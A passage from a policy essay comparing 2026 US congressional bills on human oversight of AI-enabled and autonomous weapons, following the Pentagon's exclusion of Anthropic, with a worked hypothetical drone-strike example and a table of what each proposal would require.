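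On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. Judge Henderson dissented. Anthropic was weighing its options (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). In a separate case in March, a federal judge in California had temporarily blocked other measures against the company, including the order to all agencies, finding that they were probably retaliation for its public stance.

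The September ruling concerns what the Pentagon may do about a supplier. The judges did not have to decide whether a weapon run by Claude would work or whether the country needs one.

A company's terms are a weak safeguard because they cover only that company's products, a new contract can change them, and the public may never see them. They mattered in February mostly because Congress had not written any rules. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* describes the bills that followed.

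### The bill that would "maximize uses"

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, accept the general claim that not adopting AI weapons is a security risk. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a one-page summary of their bill, they warn that failing to match Chinese and Russian investment "risks ceding decisive military advantage" and add that "speed must be matched with care". The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable" while ensuring "continuous and rigorous human oversight".

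In June, the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee put language based largely on this bill into its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang reports that the committee also took substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot. The combined text would require weapons to let humans supervise them, intervene or stop them, and to have fail-safes for manual control. Weapons would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The same draft would create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, so the committee majority was serious about adoption too.

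If these rules became law, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could no longer set them aside, because it can waive department policy but not a statute. The Pentagon's next version of the directive could not change that.

The details of the Coons–Reed bill are less strict than the summary. The bill defines two "levels of human judgment" by how dangerous a weapon's failure would be. Level 1 covers little or no risk to life, and Level 2 covers moderate to high risk. The bill doesn't specify what a person must do differently at Level 2, so the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is almost as vague as before.

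The bill would also give the main review to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who argued against human approval during the dispute with Anthropic. The current directive requires the under secretary for policy to approve as well, which gives at least one senior official outside the technology offices a say. Under the bill, each approval would last three years and cover "substantially similar" variants. The bill has separate rules for testing software changes, but much would depend on who decides what counts as similar.

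It would let the defence secretary exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors after finding it "safer and more reliable" for its intended use than approved alternatives that people supervise. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees and wait 30 days, and an objection from any one committee would block the exemption.

This test is sensible in principle because it requires the Pentagon to compare supervised and unsupervised weapons, and almost nobody has published such a comparison. Under heavy jamming, though, an unsupervised drone would almost always pass the reliability half, since the supervised one might not work at all. Safety would be harder to prove, because showing that a weapon rarely attacks the wrong object can take tens of thousands of trials. The committees' veto may also be legally weak. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let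 one chamber of Congress veto an executive decision, and a veto by a single committee has the same problem.

Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), has a different weakness. It requires supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, and manual control under jamming, but each only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could build a drone with no radio link and then argue that supervision is not appropriate to its design. Before the Pentagon could field an unsupervised weapon, testers would have to try to jam, deceive and manipulate it, and the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would then have to certify it. That is a real hurdle, but it also means the bill allows for such weapons.

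O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's provision would effectively override the president's June order by blocking the removal of humans from the kill chain. That overstates the provision's effect if the committee kept Kelly's qualifying words. The Pentagon would then have to justify and test an unsupervised weapon, which is still more than current law requires.

Testing also needs people and money. Both bills rely heavily on the director of operational test and evaluation, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If ten new weapons needed certificates and the office could afford to test only three, either the other seven would have to wait or the testers would have to be less thorough. Officials in a hurry would prefer less thorough testing.

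### Second sources and a missile exemption

A bipartisan group in the House took a shorter route. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes their aim as ensuring that humans make the final decision when the military uses lethal force. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), known as H.R. 9729, is only four pages long. It would require the Pentagon to do three things whenever it uses force with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled system:

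- identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating that use of force;
- provide for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever someone decides to use the system to kill intentionally;
- for five years, have a commander or operator verify any target with a secondary source, or with data that AI did not exclusively generate.

The word "or" in the second requirement makes the bill weaker than its sponsors say it is. Oversight alone would meet the requirement, and a person who watches a weapon and could stop it is overseeing it. The requirement also applies to the decision "to use such a system", so a lawyer could argue that a commander makes that decision at launch and that the bill requires nothing further when the weapon fires.

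The rule about second sources is more original. It addresses the outdated data at Minab, but it might not have prevented the attack on the school. An old database entry counts as data that AI did not generate, so an officer who checked the software's suggestion against that entry might have complied with the rule. The rule would work better if the second source had to be recent and independent of the first.

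H.R. 9729 exempts American missile defence systems, and any other defences against missiles, munitions or other weapons used against the United States or its forces. The sponsors evidently accept that nobody can verify a second source while ten missiles approach a ship. But the first part of the exemption covers whole systems rather than particular shots. The Patriot is a missile defence system, so the bill would not have applied to the crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003. An exemption limited to heavy missile attacks would have preserved the defence against them and still protected friendly aircraft at other times.

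Senator Adam Schiff's proposed *HALO Act* (2026) covers more of the process. It would apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or attack targets. It would therefore cover a drone swarm in which every weapon counts as semi-autonomous because software elsewhere picks the targets. The bill would also require accountable individuals for each system. Gizmodo reports that it would give a human commander the final say on any action the weapons took, and would protect whistleblowers.

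### What has happened to the defence bill

The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9. Kelly, who had written part of it, voted against it because of its cost and the president's conduct of the war with Iran. On 14 July the full Senate voted 50 to 46 in favor of taking up the bill, but doing so required 60 votes (LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026)).

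The House worked on its own rules. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI PRINT FINAL*, a subcommittee's draft, includes both a framework for rapidly deploying AI models and an update of policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the Pentagon would have to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force. The guidelines would fill a gap in Directive 3000.09, which does not cover such software, though the Pentagon would write them itself.

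*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets the House and Senate versions of the bill as partly an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that the measures before Congress still leave important gaps in civilian protection.

The U.S. House of Representatives released a new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. Its early sections promote autonomy through standards for autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, and test corridors for small drones. It is unconfirmed whether the Senate committee's sections on autonomous weapons and human oversight survived, or whether any of H.R. 9729 was added to them. Carter (2026), in *What’s in the $1.15 trillion National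 Defense Authorization Act?*, reports that the bill delivers the president's main spending request but leaves out a further $350 billion the White House wanted. Unless the final law contains rules on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's own policy, which officials can waive or rewrite, will continue to set the limits.

### One drone and one city block

The proposals are easier to compare by applying them to a single attack. Suppose a commander wants to kill a militia leader who may be hiding in a city block where 800 other people live. Staff load photographs of him onto a drone with face-recognition software, and the drone searches the windows, balconies and streets.

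Even the drone's classification is arguable, but the sounder reading is that it is an autonomous weapon meant to attack a person, so it needs the senior review. The case for calling it semi-autonomous is that a person has selected a specific target by name. But the software identifies which of the people in view is that man. Under the directive, the crew of a semi-autonomous weapon is also expected to keep everyone else out of its view as far as possible, which is hopeless in a crowded block.

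An example with invented numbers shows why the rules matter here. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the leader is in the block, and the software recognises him 90% of the time if he is but wrongly matches one in 1,000 other people. On average, a search would produce 0.45 correct matches and 0.8 wrong ones, so only 36% of matches would be the right man. Suppose an operator then checks each match against a separate source, such as the location of the leader's phone, and this check confirms 90% of correct matches and 10% of wrong ones. About 84% of confirmed matches would then be correct, but roughly one attack in six would still hit someone else. If the second source were another recognition program using the same photographs, the gain could be much smaller.

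The table shows what each set of rules would apparently require if the drone can fire based on its own target match. It covers two cases, one in which an operator has a working video link and one in which the drone loses contact once it starts searching.

| Rules | With a working link | With no link |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Senior review of the weapon, but no approval of the match | The same, if the drone stays within its commander's limits |
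| Anthropic's terms | Claude could not make the decision to fire | Claude could not make the decision to fire |
| OpenAI's published terms | Little beyond the directive | The model could not run, because it is only in the cloud |
| Coons–Reed bill | Someone must monitor the drone and be able to deactivate it | Forbidden, unless the secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised weapons and no committee objects |
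| Kelly's bill | Supervision, a way to stop the attack, and records | Possible if the testing director certifies the drone |
| H.R. 9729 | Named people responsible, oversight, and a second source for the target | Possibly allowed if a person approves the launch and verifies the target beforehand |
| HALO Act | A commander has the final say | Apparently forbidden |

An "any lawful use" contract would add no limits to those in the directive and the law of war. The law would still forbid the attack if the commander could not reasonably expect it to hit the right man, and it is hard to see how anyone could expect that with a 36% chance of a correct match. Existing law may therefore be stricter here than most of the bills. But this depends on the commander knowing the 36% figure, which the testing and record-keeping rules would provide.

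H.R. 9729 is the hardest to apply, because "target" could mean the name or the person on the balcony. An officer could verify the name before launch by confirming with an informant that the leader is a lawful target and lives in the block, but the drone could still kill his brother. If "target" means the person on the balcony, someone has to look at each match, and the drone without a link could not be used at all.

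The rules also differ in how much harm they would prevent. If the link worked, the Coons–Reed bill would let the drone fire while an operator watched. If the software fired two seconds after finding a match, the operator would have little chance of noticing that it had the wrong man. The HALO Act would require the drone to wait for the operator's approval. That pause would also satisfy the five-second minimum that ARI proposed. In this attack, the target probably wouldn't escape during a pause of up to a minute, because he wouldn't know he had been found.

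### Where "adopt and supervise" runs out

A government that takes seriously the claim that not adopting AI weapons is a security risk can adopt them and still insist on human oversight for much of what its armed forces do. Requiring human approval brings little or no military disadvantage in planned strikes and in attacks with terminal guidance. Both the Coons–Reed bill and H.R. 9729 allow automatic defence against fast missiles.

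The formula gets harder to apply as the number of weapons grows, and "maximize uses" is meant to increase that number. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones and looks at each screen for three seconds a minute. If a drone takes ten seconds from choosing a target to firing, it will do both between two looks about four times out of five. The operator would still satisfy a loose definition of monitoring. Software could alert the operator whenever a drone chose a target, but oversight would then rely on another program. Making the drone wait for a reply would bring back human approval. A law that requires continuous oversight should therefore limit how many weapons one person may oversee, or at least require the Pentagon to test how many a person can oversee.

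No one can supervise a drone that is searching for vehicles or people beyond the range of any communications link. Congress could forbid such missions and accept that some enemy supply trucks will get through. It could allow them only against military equipment in places with no civilians, or it could trust the secretary and the testers to judge each weapon. The Coons–Reed bill mostly leaves the decision to the secretary and the testers. That approach is defensible for a stretch of sea or an evacuated front line, but less so for a city block, where the comparison with supervised weapons would be hardest to make and a mistake would do the most harm.

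H.R. 9729 would at least produce some evidence of how far its procedures prevent or delay the use of force, because the defence secretary would have to report this to Congress within a year of the bill's passage. Supporters of faster adoption have never published a good estimate of this. But the bill does not require the Pentagon to count how many wrong targets the second source exposed, though one more line would add that requirement. Congress could therefore receive a full account of the force the checks prevented or delayed and almost nothing on the mistakes they stopped.
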